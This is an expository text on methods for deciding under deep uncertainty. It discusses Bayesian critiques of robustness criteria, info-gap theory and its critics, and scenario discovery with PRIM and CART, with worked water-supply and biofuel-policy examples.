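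### Do the criteria hide probabilities?

Bayesians hold that a rational person can express any uncertainty as probabilities and should choose the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes to that person, weighted by their probabilities. They object that people who use robustness criteria and refuse to state probabilities still assume them implicitly.

A share such as "three futures out of four" gives every sampled future equal weight. Suppose the analysts add two more very dry futures in which the plans perform exactly as they did in future 4. A now keeps its regret within 10 in three of six futures, B in two and C in four. C moves from joint last to first, although nobody has learned anything new about the projects.

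Copies of this kind don't affect Wald's and Savage's criteria, but both depend on the most extreme futures in the set. If the analysts leave out the very dry future, B ranks first under Wald's criterion and A under Savage's. Leaving a future out, as a narrower range would have done in Lima, has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

The threshold contains an unstated value judgment. With a limit of 10, a regret of 11 counts as a failure, and so does a regret of 35. A Bayesian would include how much worse the larger loss is in the calculation. If the city picks C, a Bayesian can reply that, assuming the other three futures are equally likely, C maximises the average only if the very dry future has more than a 57 percent chance. A city that picks C without believing the chance is that high must think that low results hurt more than the dollar figures suggest, and could say so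 directly.

Advocates of robust methods can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion that a group needs a single probability distribution. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007), Lempert and Collins represent deep uncertainty with a set of plausible probability distributions. Analysts calculate each plan's average performance under each distribution and look for a plan that does well under all of them.

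Suppose that one expert gives the four futures probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Plan | Average, first expert | Average, second expert | Largest shortfall from the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 41 | 8.5 |
| B | 63 | 49.5 | 6 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 24 |

The first expert would choose A and the second would choose B. B's average is never more than 6 below the best, so both could accept it without settling their dispute about rainfall. A Bayesian might suggest averaging the two experts' probabilities. Equal weights give every future a probability of 0.25, which is Laplace's criterion, and B again comes out best. But A is best if the first expert gets more than about 59 percent of the weight, and the parties may disagree about that weight as much as they did about rainfall.

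Lempert and Collins tested the approach on a simulated lake. A town gains from releasing pollution into the lake, but above some unknown level the water may become choked with algae, perhaps permanently. They compared maximizing expected utility, a precautionary approach, and three versions of robustness. The first version gives up some of the best possible performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, the second seeks acceptable performance over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three versions identified similar plans.

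Lempert and Collins (2007) concluded that robust plans may be preferable to the optimum, the plan that maximises expected utility, when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from. This conclusion comes from one simple model, and Lempert helped to create RDM. It implies that maximising expected utility may do just as well when uncertainty is modest or the options are few.

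*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as accepting a small loss in expected performance for a large gain in the worst cases. Under the first expert's probabilities, switching from A to B lowers the average from 69 to 63 and raises the worst result from 10 to 30. This definition explicitly uses a probability distribution, and the parties can decide whether raising the worst result by 20 justifies lowering the average by 6.

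The Bayesian objection therefore holds against any claim that a robustness score is free of assumptions. Using a set of distributions also requires assumptions, since somebody has to decide which experts to include. But it keeps the disagreement visible to the parties, who may find that it doesn't affect which plan they choose.

### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory, the relative of RDM that starts from a best guess. It defines a plan's robustness as follows:

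ĥ(p) = the largest h for which v(p, f) ≥ t in every future f in U(h)

Here U(h) is the set of all futures within distance h of the best guess, and h is the "horizon of uncertainty". When h is 0, the set contains only the best guess, and it expands as h grows. The plan with the largest ĥ is the most robust.

Suppose a city expects demand of 1,110 million cubic metres a year, needs to meet 90 percent of it, and expects no change in river flow. It is comparing reservoirs with desalination plants. The reservoirs would supply 1,200 million if flows stay the same, and proportionally more or less if they change. The desalination plants would supply 1,150 million in any weather.

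Let h be the proportional error in both demand and flow. In the worst case, demand is higher by h and flow is lower by h. The reservoirs suffice if 1,200 × (1 − h) ≥ 0.9 × 1,110 × (1 + h), which allows an error of up to 9.1 percent. Desalination suffices if 1,150 ≥ 0.9 × 1,110 × (1 + h), which allows up to 15.1 percent. By this measure, desalination is more robust.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the most persistent critic of info-gap decision theory, objects that its calculation examines only the neighbourhood of the initial estimate. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the method cannot deal with the severe uncertainty for which its advocates recommend it. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he argues that it is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast, and nobody knows anything about how likely each possibility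 is.

In the example, sampling evenly over the ranges of demand and river flow used in Lima reverses the info-gap ranking. The reservoirs meet the goal in about 64 percent of futures and desalination in about 52 percent. Reservoirs can cope with very high demand when the rivers are full, but the info-gap calculation leaves this out because it stops at the first failure. The info-gap ranking also depends on the city's guess. If the city expected flows to be 30 percent higher, the reservoirs could tolerate an error of 21.9 percent and would become the more robust choice.

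In answers to common questions, Ben-Haim (2010) rejects the charge that the analysis is local. He writes that the sets U(h) usually expand without limit and that the analyst never assumes a true horizon. He agrees that changing the best guess usually changes the decision, but says this does not mean anyone believes the guess, since the calculation is meant to find out how wrong it can be.

This answers part of the objection. Info-gap analysts need not decide in advance how large the error might be, which is useful when they have a reasonable estimate but don't know how accurate it is. But an unlimited family of sets does not help if the calculation stops at the nearest failure. If the estimate is a wild guess, the distance to that failure is little guide to how a plan would do across the other possibilities. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison for this reason. They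 also note that the usual calculation assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. In the example, a 10 percent error in demand always comes with a 10 percent error in flow, though the city may know far more about its population than about its rivers.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap's measure is a simple case of Wald's maximin. The analyst can choose a pair (p, h) and score it h if plan p passes in every future in U(h), and minus infinity otherwise. Maximising the worst score then gives ĥ. Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can always describe the choice after the fact, but denies that the two rules lead people to the same decisions.

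The water example supports Ben-Haim on this point. If the city believes that its errors could reach 10 percent, reservoirs would meet 88 percent of demand in the worst case and desalination would meet 94 percent, so maximin favours desalination. But if the city must meet all of its demand, info-gap favours the reservoirs, because they can tolerate an error of 3.9 percent and desalination only 3.6 percent. The two disagree partly because Sniedovich is describing the mathematics and Ben-Haim is describing what a planner with a fixed requirement would do.

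On the Bayesian objection, Ben-Haim also denies that info-gap implicitly assumes all futures are equally likely, because U(h) is compatible with countless probability distributions and gives no reason to prefer one. He adds that, under certain conditions, any change to a plan that raises its info-gap robustness also raises its probability of success, even if nobody knows that probability. Those conditions don't hold in the city's case when futures are spread evenly over Lima's ranges, since desalination then has the higher info-gap robustness but the lower chance of meeting the 90 percent goal. An analyst with a doubtful estimate can at least repeat the info-gap calculation from several guesses, such as one from each expert, and check whether the same plan comes first.

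## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Planners can use a robustness score to compare plans, but they cannot see from it what a plan's bad futures have in common. If a water plan fails in a third of its futures, the utility still does not know whether to worry about dry rivers, rapid growth or only the two together. Scenario discovery is the search for that pattern. Analysts work in four stages:

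1. They run the plan through many futures to build the ensemble.
2. They label each run as a case of interest or not, usually by checking the result against a threshold.
3. They use an algorithm to search for a box, a region of futures with lower and upper limits on a few uncertain factors, that holds many cases of interest and little else.
4. They choose among the candidate boxes, and run more futures or search again if none is good enough.

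The literature often calls the chosen box a "scenario", but analysts find it differently than in ordinary scenario planning, where a group usually picks two or three driving forces at the start and writes a story around each combination. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that this discards interesting combinations before anyone has examined them. In scenario discovery, analysts vary every factor first and narrow the list only after they have the results.

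The labels record only whether a plan failed, so a box describes the conditions under which it fails but not how badly. Analysts who care about severity can relabel the stored runs using a stricter threshold and search for boxes again.

### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts judge a box by three qualities. Two of them have simple formulas:

Coverage = cases of interest inside the box / all cases of interest

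Density = cases of interest inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose a water plan fails in 20 of 100 futures, and 12 of those failures lie in a box of 16 futures with high demand and low river flow. The box has a coverage of 12/20, or 60 percent, and a density of 12/16, or 75 percent. If analysts widen the limits until the box holds 40 futures, 18 of them failures, coverage rises to 90 percent and density falls to 45 percent. A box around all 100 futures has perfect coverage and a density of 20 percent, but it doesn't show which conditions lead to failure. A density therefore means little until analysts compare it with the failure rate across all the futures.

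Coverage and density are called recall and precision in machine learning, as the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) notes.

Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use a box, and it has no agreed formula. Bryant's slides *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009) define it only as something that decreases as the number of boxes and the number of limited factors grow. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists several similar proxies and cites the scenario planner Schwartz, who recommended at most three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties. Such counts are crude because three familiar factors may be easier to discuss than one unfamiliar technical parameter.

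The three qualities trade off against one another, and according to Bryant's slides, no all-purpose formula exists for combining them. The right balance depends on what the group will do with the box. If entering the box would trigger an expensive response, the group needs high density, because every harmless future inside the box is a potential false alarm. If the group mainly fears being caught unprepared, it needs high coverage. Most scenario discovery software therefore produces a range of candidate boxes and lets people choose.

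### How PRIM searches for a box

Analysts most often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) algorithm for this search. The statisticians Friedman and Fisher published it in 1999 as a general way to find regions of a dataset where an output is unusually high. RAND researchers later adapted it to model runs labelled as cases of interest or not.

PRIM starts with a box around all the runs and then peels it. It tries cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each factor's range, makes the one cut that most improves the box, and repeats the process on what remains. The table shows the first step, with slices of 10 percent, for the water plan that fails in 20 of 100 futures.

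| Slice the program could cut | Failures in the slice | Density of the remaining 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs with the lowest demand | 1 | 19/90 = 21.1% |
| 10 runs with the highest demand | 5 | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| 10 runs with the lowest river flow | 6 | 14/90 = 15.6% |
| 10 runs with the highest river flow | 0 | 20/90 = 22.2% |

The program cuts the runs with the highest river flow, since this raises the density most. The next cut removes 9 of the remaining 90 runs and the one after that removes about 8, so the box shrinks gradually towards the futures with low flow and high demand. Peeling stops when no cut raises the density or when the box reaches a minimum size. In EMA Workbench, a widely used open-source Python package, the default slice is 5 percent of the runs in the box and the default minimum size is 5 percent of all runs, according to its *prim* manual page.

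PRIM is "patient" because each cut removes little data. With slices of 10 percent, it can make about 28 cuts before 882 runs shrink to 45. A method that halves the data each time would reach a similar size after about four cuts. One poor cut therefore does limited damage, and the program has many chances to bring in other factors.

The simplest scoring rule is to maximise the density of the remaining runs:

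choose the slice b that maximises ȳ(B − b)

Here B is the current box, B − b is the box without the slice, and ȳ is the share of runs that are cases of interest. This rule works well when all slices are about the same size. It works less well when a factor has only a few categories, such as whether a set of projects can go ahead, because cutting one category may remove half the runs at once. The workbench therefore divides the gain in density by the number of runs, n, that the cut removes:

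choose the slice b that maximises [ȳ(B − b) − ȳ(B)] / [n(B) − n(B − b)]

Suppose that the futures in the water example also divide evenly between "projects feasible" and "projects blocked", and that 6 of the 20 failures occur when the projects are feasible. Cutting the feasible futures leaves 14 failures in 50 runs, a density of 28 percent, so the simple rule selects this cut over any slice in the table. But it gains 8 percentage points by removing 50 runs, or 0.16 points per run, while cutting the highest river flows gains 2.2 points by removing 10 runs, or 0.22 per run. The workbench's rule therefore selects the river-flow cut, which keeps all 20 failures in the box.

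After peeling, the program does pasting, in which it tries adding thin slices back at the edges of the box and keeps any that improve it. This helps because limits the program set early, when the box was large, may be tighter than necessary once it has added limits on other factors.

Each cut produces a new candidate box, and the software plots the boxes with coverage on one axis and density on the other. The curve starts at full coverage and low density and usually moves towards low coverage and high density. Colours show how many factors each box limits. The analyst chooses a box from this trade-off curve that suits the decision, often at a point after which each further gain in density means losing much more coverage.

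If the chosen box misses many cases of interest, the analyst can look for another. In this stage, which the online guide Uncertain Futures calls "covering", the analyst removes every run inside the chosen box from the dataset and repeats the peeling on the rest. The search ends when the remaining cases are too few or too scattered to describe.

### A worked example: the cost of renewable fuel

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Bryant and Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery on a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would become unacceptably expensive. The simulation model came from a RAND study, *Impacts on U.S. Energy Expenditures and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions of Increasing Renewable-Energy Use* (Toman, Griffin and Lempert, 2008). Bryant and Lempert used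 Latin hypercube sampling to vary nine factors, listed here as Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen report them.

| Uncertain factor | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (plant material for fuel) | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 per ton |
| Elasticity of demand for transportation fuel | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton |
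| Electricity produced alongside the fuel | 0 to 2 kWh per gallon |
| Distribution of the biomass supply | 0 to 1 |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to +10% |

The backstop price is what producers pay for more biomass once the low-cost supply runs out. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly drivers respond to fuel prices. At −0.2, a 10 percent price rise cuts consumption by about 2 percent, and at −0.8 by about 8 percent.

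The policy costs too much in 89 of the ensemble's 882 runs, a failure rate of 10.1 percent. These runs are the cases of interest. The results below come from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that repeats the analysis on the original data with slices of 10 percent. Its figures differ slightly from the 2010 figures, mainly because the two programs use different scoring rules, but according to the tutorial the conclusions are the same.

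With nine factors, PRIM can choose among 18 slices at each step. The table shows some of the boxes it produced, with counts calculated from the tutorial's percentages.

| Box | Factors limited | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Box 21 | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Purest box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The purest box is defined by six conditions, and the policy costs too much in all 45 of its runs. But the box misses 44 of the 89 failures, and few audiences could keep six conditions in mind. Like Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial instead uses box 21, which captures 22 more failures with two fewer conditions but includes 20 runs in which the policy's cost is acceptable.

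The analyst then has to check whether all four limits in box 21 belong there, because an algorithm that tries so many cuts can pick up chance patterns in the sample. Uncertain Futures describes two checks. The first, the resampling test, shows whether a search on other data would limit the same factors. The workbench repeats the search on a random half of the runs, finds the box closest to the original in coverage or density, and records which factors that box limits. The tutorial does this ten times. The second, the quasi-p-value, estimates how likely it is that the algorithm limited a factor by chance.

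| Factor | Resamples that limit it | Quasi-p-value in box 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand | 100% | below 0.000001 |
| Backstop price of biomass | 100% | below 0.000001 |
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 100% | 0.000005 |
| Biofuel production cost | 90% | 0.157 |
| Biofuel yield | 20% | not limited |
| Electricity produced alongside the fuel | 20% | not limited |

The other three factors never appeared in the resampled boxes. Three of the four limits in box 21 easily pass both the resampling and quasi-p-value checks. The fourth, on production cost, appeared in nine of ten resamples, but its quasi-p-value is well above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

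The arithmetic behind the quasi-p-value explains the conflict. Without the limit on production cost, the box would hold 95 runs and 68 failures, a density of 71.6 percent. With the limit, it holds 87 runs and 67 failures. The test treats the 87 runs as independent draws, each with a 71.6 percent chance of failure, and calculates the chance of getting 67 failures or more:

q = Σ C(87, k) · 0.716ᵏ · 0.284⁸⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 67 to 87

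The answer is about 0.16, so a density of 77 percent is not clearly different from 72 percent in a sample this small. The limit may still reflect a real effect. It excludes only production costs below $72.65, roughly the cheapest 8 percent of the range, and seven of the eight runs it removes are not failures, as one would expect if very cheap production helps keep the policy affordable. But a fourth condition, "unless production is exceptionally cheap", adds little for a decision maker, and the tutorial drops it.

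The final box limits three factors and contains 95 runs, 68 of them failures. Compared with box 21, coverage rises slightly to 76 percent and density falls to 72 percent. The policy fails about seven times as often inside this box as across the ensemble.

The author then removed those 95 runs and searched again. The remaining 787 runs included 21 failures, or 2.7 percent. The program rejected the box it found this time because its score was 0.354, below the required 0.8. The tutorial calls this score coverage, but it must be density, because 0.354 of 21 failures is not a whole number, while 17 failures in 48 runs gives 0.354. The rejected box therefore held 17 of the 21 failures that the final box had missed, along with 31 runs in which the policy worked.

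Rejecting such a box is a judgment call. Together, the two boxes would have covered 85 of the 89 failures, or 96 percent, with a combined density of 59 percent. A group that worried most about overlooking failures might have accepted both boxes, while one that wanted a short, reliable warning would keep the single box.

### What the decision maker would hear

The final box has these limits:

- The supply of low-cost biomass is between 450 and 756 million tons.
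- The backstop price of biomass is between $150 and $200 per ton.
- The elasticity of demand is between −0.42 and −0.20.

One end of each interval is simply the edge of the range that the analysts tested, so there are only three limits to explain. In plain words:

"In most of the futures we tested, the policy cost too much when three things happened together: the country had less than about 750 million tons of cheap biomass, additional biomass cost over $150 a ton, and drivers cut their fuel use by less than about 4 percent when prices rose by 10 percent."

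The combination makes economic sense. If drivers hardly cut back, the country burns more fuel, and a quarter of that total has to come from renewable sources. Producers then use up the cheap biomass and have to buy the rest at the backstop price. Each condition alone would be less of a problem. For instance, a high backstop price matters little if the cheap supply is large enough to meet the target.

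The density of 72 percent is a share of sampled runs, not a probability, so "the policy cost too much in most of the futures we tested" is more accurate than "the policy will probably cost too much".

A listener could also wrongly assume that the sentence covers every failure. It covers 68 and leaves out 21, nearly a quarter of the total. In those 21 futures, at least one of the three conditions did not hold. A briefing should include that number, for example by adding that the policy also cost too much in 21 of the other 787 futures.

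The sentence also contains nothing about technology. RAND's summary of the 2008 study concluded that meeting the target with limited effect on spending would require significant progress in both renewable technology and biomass production. The box reflects the need for biomass, but the author removed production cost, the only technology factor in box 21. Another algorithm better shows where technology matters.

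### The same runs in CART

Classification and Regression Trees (CART) divide the runs by successive yes-or-no splits. At each step, the program tries every factor and every dividing point, and makes the split that leaves the two groups as uniform as possible. It then splits each group in the same way until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are called leaves, and each one is a box, since the splits leading to it set limits on the factors.

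CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ fᵢ²

Here fᵢ is the share of the group's runs in class i. With only two classes, failures and successes, G is 0 when all the runs are of one kind and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. Failures make up 10.1 percent of the 882 biofuel runs, so G = 1 − 0.101² − 0.899², or about 0.181.

One possible split in the tree separates the 173 runs with an elasticity between −0.3165 and −0.2 from the other 709. The smaller group has 64 failures and an impurity of 0.466, and the larger has 25 failures and an impurity of 0.068. The average impurity, weighted by the number of runs, is 0.146. A split at −0.439 would give a higher average, 0.152, so the program uses the split at −0.3165. It then divides the runs by elasticity again, by the backstop price and by biofuel yield.

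According to EMA Workbench's *cart* manual page, each leaf must hold at least 5 percent of the runs by default. That is 44 runs here. The tutorial's tree has eight leaves.

| Leaf | Elasticity of demand | Other limits | Runs | Failures | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 to −0.439 | Yield below 81.65 gallons per ton | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | −0.8 to −0.439 | Yield above 81.65 gallons per ton | 482 | 0 | 0% |
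| 3 | −0.439 to −0.3165 | Backstop price below $144 | 91 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.439 to −0.3165 | Backstop price $144 to $171 | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| 5 | −0.439 to −0.3165 | Backstop price above $171 | 46 | 20 | 43% |
| 6 | −0.3165 to −0.2 | Backstop price below $148, yield below 89 gallons per ton | 44 | 10 | 23% |
| 7 | −0.3165 to −0.2 | Backstop price below $148, yield above 89 gallons per ton | 45 | 0 | 0% |
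| 8 | −0.3165 to −0.2 | Backstop price above $148 | 84 | 54 | 64% |

Unlike PRIM, CART assigns every run to a leaf, so analysts can also see where the policy works. The policy never failed in leaves 2, 3 and 7, which together hold 618 runs, or 70 percent of the ensemble. Knowing that the policy never cost too much when drivers responded strongly to prices and yields were above 82 gallons may be as useful to a decision maker as knowing when it fails.

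Leaf 8 is the closest match to PRIM's final box, and analysts can add other leaves to capture more failures.

| Box or group of leaves | Factors limited | Runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, final box | 3 | 95 | 76% | 72% |
| CART, leaf 8 | 2 | 84 | 61% | 64% |
| CART, leaves 5 and 8 | 2 | 130 | 83% | 57% |
| CART, leaves 5, 6 and 8 | 3 | 174 | 94% | 48% |

PRIM's box has higher coverage and higher density than leaf 8, but it needs a third factor, the supply of low-cost biomass. CART never uses that factor, partly because of the minimum leaf size. Leaf 8 has 84 runs, and dividing it again would require at least 88, so the program could not test whether biomass supply separates the leaf's 54 failures from its 30 successes. An analyst could lower the minimum, but might then get more and smaller leaves that are harder to explain.

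The tree also identifies about half of the failures that the final box misses. These are the ten in leaf 6, which all have a backstop price below $148, while PRIM's box starts at $150. In these futures, drivers respond weakly and each ton of biomass yields less than 89 gallons of fuel. Producers therefore need more biomass for the same amount of fuel, which may be why the policy costs too much even at a lower backstop price. The box also misses the single failure in leaf 1, where drivers respond more strongly than the box allows. The other ten missed failures are somewhere in leaves 4, 5 and 8, and have more low-cost biomass than the box allows or fall just beyond one of its other two limits.

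The policy failed in 10 of the 44 runs in leaf 6, more than twice the rate across the ensemble, so a decision maker who had heard only the plain sentence might wrongly conclude that the policy is safe as long as extra biomass costs less than $150 a ton. Leaf 7 has the same limits on price and elasticity but higher yields, and the policy failed in none of its 45 runs. Technology therefore matters, but mainly in a part of the ensemble that PRIM's box excludes.

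Neither algorithm is better in general, according to a 2008 RAND comparison cited by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen. PRIM can limit too many factors or merge separate regions into one box, though the analyst can correct it. CART runs without the analyst's help, but it can produce too many boxes, and they can be lopsided. Because it makes the best available split at each step, it can also miss a pattern that would appear only after a less promising first split. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen suggest running several algorithms and combining the results, which takes little extra time because the slow part, running the simulation, is already done. Researchers have also developed variants of PRIM and standard tests for comparing algorithms.

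For the biofuel policy, an analyst could use PRIM's box for the main warning and leaf 6 for a second one: "The policy also cost too much in almost a quarter of the futures where extra biomass was cheaper, drivers hardly cut back, and each ton of biomass gave less than 89 gallons of fuel." The second warning rests on only ten failures, and the algorithm fitted the 89-gallon limit to these particular runs. The team should run a few hundred more futures in that region to check whether the pattern holds before putting the warning in a briefing.

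## How the discovered conditions can mislead

A box such as the one for the biofuel policy summarises several hundred runs in a sentence or two, and even a correct summary can mislead. Readers can mistake the density for a probability, the label "failure" covers both slight and disastrous shortfalls, and the failures may not form a rectangular region. The algorithm can also miss the best box or set its limits to match chance patterns in the runs. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these problems, but most make the result harder to explain.

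### A density depends on the ranges

In the info-gap example, the reservoirs fail, meaning they supply less than 90 percent of demand, in 36 percent of futures spread evenly over Lima's ranges. The box "river flow falls" has a coverage of 86 percent and a density of 79 percent. The table shows the effect of widening only the range of demand.

| Range of demand (million m³ a year) | Failures among all futures | Density of the box "river flow falls" |
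|---|---|---|
| 730 to 1,790 | 36% | 79% |
| 400 to 1,790 | 28% | 62% |
| 730 to 2,200 | 47% | 85% |

Every row has the same reservoirs, rivers and definition of failure. Anyone who took 79 percent as the chance of failure in a drier climate would have to lower it to 62 percent only because an analyst chose to include lower demand.

The density changes here because the box sets no limit on demand. Widening a factor's range beyond a limit that the box does set has a different effect. In the biofuel study, only one of the 528 runs with an elasticity below −0.439 failed. If the team had tested elasticities down to −1.4 instead of −0.8, it would have added about 882 runs, and probably almost none would have failed. The box's density would still be 72 percent, but the failure rate across the ensemble would drop from 10 to 5 percent. The analysts could then report that the policy fails fourteen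 times as often inside the box as across the ensemble, instead of seven times.

To turn a density into a probability, somebody has to judge how likely the futures are:

probability of failure in the box = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the runs i inside the box

Here yᵢ is 1 if the plan fails in run i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight a person gives to that future. Density is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Suppose two experts both consider every fall in river flow equally likely. One expects demand to stay at 855 million, which gives a 40 percent chance of failure inside the box. The other expects demand above 1,340 million, which makes failure certain.

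Weighting the runs equally also treats the factors as independent, so if dry years raised demand, the density would understate the danger. Analysts can recalculate the probability from the stored runs once each party has stated its weights.

### What a pass-or-fail label hides

About 19 percent of the failures in the reservoir example are near misses, in which supply still meets at least 80 percent of demand. In another 42 percent, supply meets less than 60 percent of demand. The box "river flow falls" contains all of these severe failures. Failures make up 79 percent of the box's futures (its density), but severe failures make up only 39 percent, so a listener who hears only the density may imagine a much worse problem.

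The threshold also affects how common failure appears to be. The plan would fail in 33 percent of futures if the goal were to meet 85 percent of demand, and in 40 percent if the goal were 95 percent. Repeating the search at several thresholds takes little computation, but the group then has several boxes to compare.

Changing the threshold does not help when the pass/fail label does not reflect the timing of the failures. Under SEDAPAL's standard, a plan fails if it misses its target in 55 of 540 months. Those months could be a single drought lasting four and a half years, or a little more than one bad month a year for 45 years. A city might get through the scattered months with storage tanks but survive the drought only with a new source of water.

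*Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering* (2020) describes a remedy. Analysts keep each run's results over time, use a clustering algorithm to group runs that behave alike, and then search for the input conditions behind each group. They can then aim different measures at different kinds of failure. However, someone has to decide how many groups to use and what counts as alike, and the resulting groups may not match anything the decision makers care about.

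More groups also make the search harder. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared three methods on 286 runs of a model of the world economy, which earlier researchers had sorted into five types of future and a remainder. Running PRIM separately for each type produced five short descriptions of uneven quality. One box held 21 of the 23 runs of its type, while another held only 13 of 28. Separate searches can also produce overlapping boxes, so that a future in the overlap has two labels.

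The researchers also adapted PRIM to handle all the types at once by using CART's Gini impurity, G, to choose each slice:

choose the slice b that maximises [G(B) − G(B − b)] / [n(B) − n(B − b)]

This version described some types well but found no box for one type and no clear description of two others. CART classified every run in a single search but needed 15 boxes.

### Failures that do not fit a rectangle

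In the reservoir example, the plan fails when demand is too high for the available water. On a chart of demand against river flow, the boundary between failure and success is a slanted line, so a rectangle can only approximate it.

| Rule for when the plan fails | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| River flow falls | 86% | 79% |
| River flow falls and demand exceeds 1,000 million m³ | 75% | 91% |
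| Supply is less than 90 percent of demand | 100% | 100% |

The last rule is the most accurate, and it is also the easiest to understand because the ratio of supply to demand is meaningful to a water utility. Analysts can add such a ratio to the dataset as an extra factor before they search, but only if they already suspect which factors offset each other.

In *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations*, Dalal, Han and colleagues (2013) tried to find slanted boundaries automatically. Their method, PCA-PRIM, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out, rotates the data so that these directions become the new axes, and then runs PRIM as usual. Each limit now applies to a weighted sum of the original factors.

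Suppose analysts rescale river flow and demand so that each runs from 0 to 1. A perfect rotation would give the rule "the plan fails when flow minus 0.53 times demand is below 0.10". This means "supply is less than 90 percent of demand", but few people would recognise it. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews to study how people judge such scenarios.

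PCA-PRIM also rotates the whole dataset by the same angle, so it cannot follow a boundary that slants one way in one region and another way elsewhere. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ter Horst (2025) notes that Dalal and colleagues themselves reported poor results on pentagons, rings and circles. The method also works poorly with categorical factors, because a category such as "projects blocked" cannot sensibly be added to a river flow.

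When failures lie in separate regions, one box around all of them also includes the successes between them. Covering avoids this by deleting the runs in each box before the next search. The EMA Workbench manual describes an alternative, proposed by Guivarch and colleagues in 2016, that keeps those runs but relabels them all as successes, which steers the next search away from that region.

Deleting the first box's runs and relabelling its failures as non-failures can give very different densities for the same second box. Suppose the second box holds 60 runs, 20 of which also lie in the first box. Fifteen of those 20 are failures, as are 24 of the other 40. After deletion, the program reports a density of 24/40, or 60 percent. After relabelling, it reports 24/60, or 40 percent. The second box's true density is 39/60, or 65 percent, and analysts should recalculate it on the original runs before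 they quote it. Each extra box also gives the audience another set of conditions to remember.

### Searches that stop at a poor box

PRIM always makes the cut that looks best at the moment. It can therefore end up with conditions that are better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall, or reach a point where no cut looks better than another.

PRIM can miss failures that depend on a combination of factors. Suppose a dam floods farmland when the river is high and demand is low, and runs short of water when the river is low and demand is high. If the two factors are independent and each is equally likely to be high or low, the dam fails in half of the futures. Every thin slice along either factor also contains about 50 percent failures, so no first cut improves the box, and PRIM either stops at once or follows a chance difference between slices. Yet a box limited to a low river and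 high demand would contain only failures.

Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, ran PRIM many times, each time on a random selection of factors, and combined the results. Bagging, a standard machine learning technique, averages out the quirks of individual searches. On three published cases, their version performed better on new data than ordinary PRIM, handled mixed types of factors better and was less prone to fitting chance patterns. However, analysts can no longer show a group the single sequence of cuts that led to the box.

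Another remedy is to search for good boxes directly. *A generalized many‐objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2019) treats coverage, density and the number of limited factors as three goals to pursue together. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a varied set of boxes, makes small changes to them, and keeps those that no other box beats on all three goals. It rejects any box with a limit that fails the quasi-p-value test.

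Kwakkel compared the evolutionary algorithm with an improved use of PRIM, which repeats the search on subsets of the factors and keeps the best boxes. Nine factors have 511 possible subsets, so even this takes many searches. The evolutionary algorithm did slightly better on all three goals, but both methods found essentially the same regions. Kwakkel's slides on the same work say the algorithm needs a lot of computation, so it is hard to justify when a group wants answers during a meeting.

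### Boxes fitted to too few runs

With a small ensemble, PRIM can place limits on factors that have no effect. Suppose a box has shrunk to 60 runs, half of them failures, and seven factors are irrelevant. A 5 percent slice contains three runs, and there is a 12 percent chance that none of them is a failure. PRIM can cut 14 such slices, one at each end of each irrelevant factor, so there is roughly an 83 percent chance that at least one contains no failures. Cutting that slice raises the density of failures in the box and adds a meaningless condition to the briefing. With 600 runs in the box, each slice would contain 30 runs, and the chance that any slice had no failures would be negligible.

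*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) also describes how small slices, which analysts generally prefer, can lead PRIM to cut off the ends of a range that the box should span completely.

The density is also uncertain. Its standard error is √(d(1 − d)/n), where d is the density and n is the number of runs in the box. For the final biofuel box, with a density of 72 percent and 95 runs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With a quarter as many runs, it would be about 18. Even these margins are too small, because the algorithm chose the box's limits to make the density high on these same runs.

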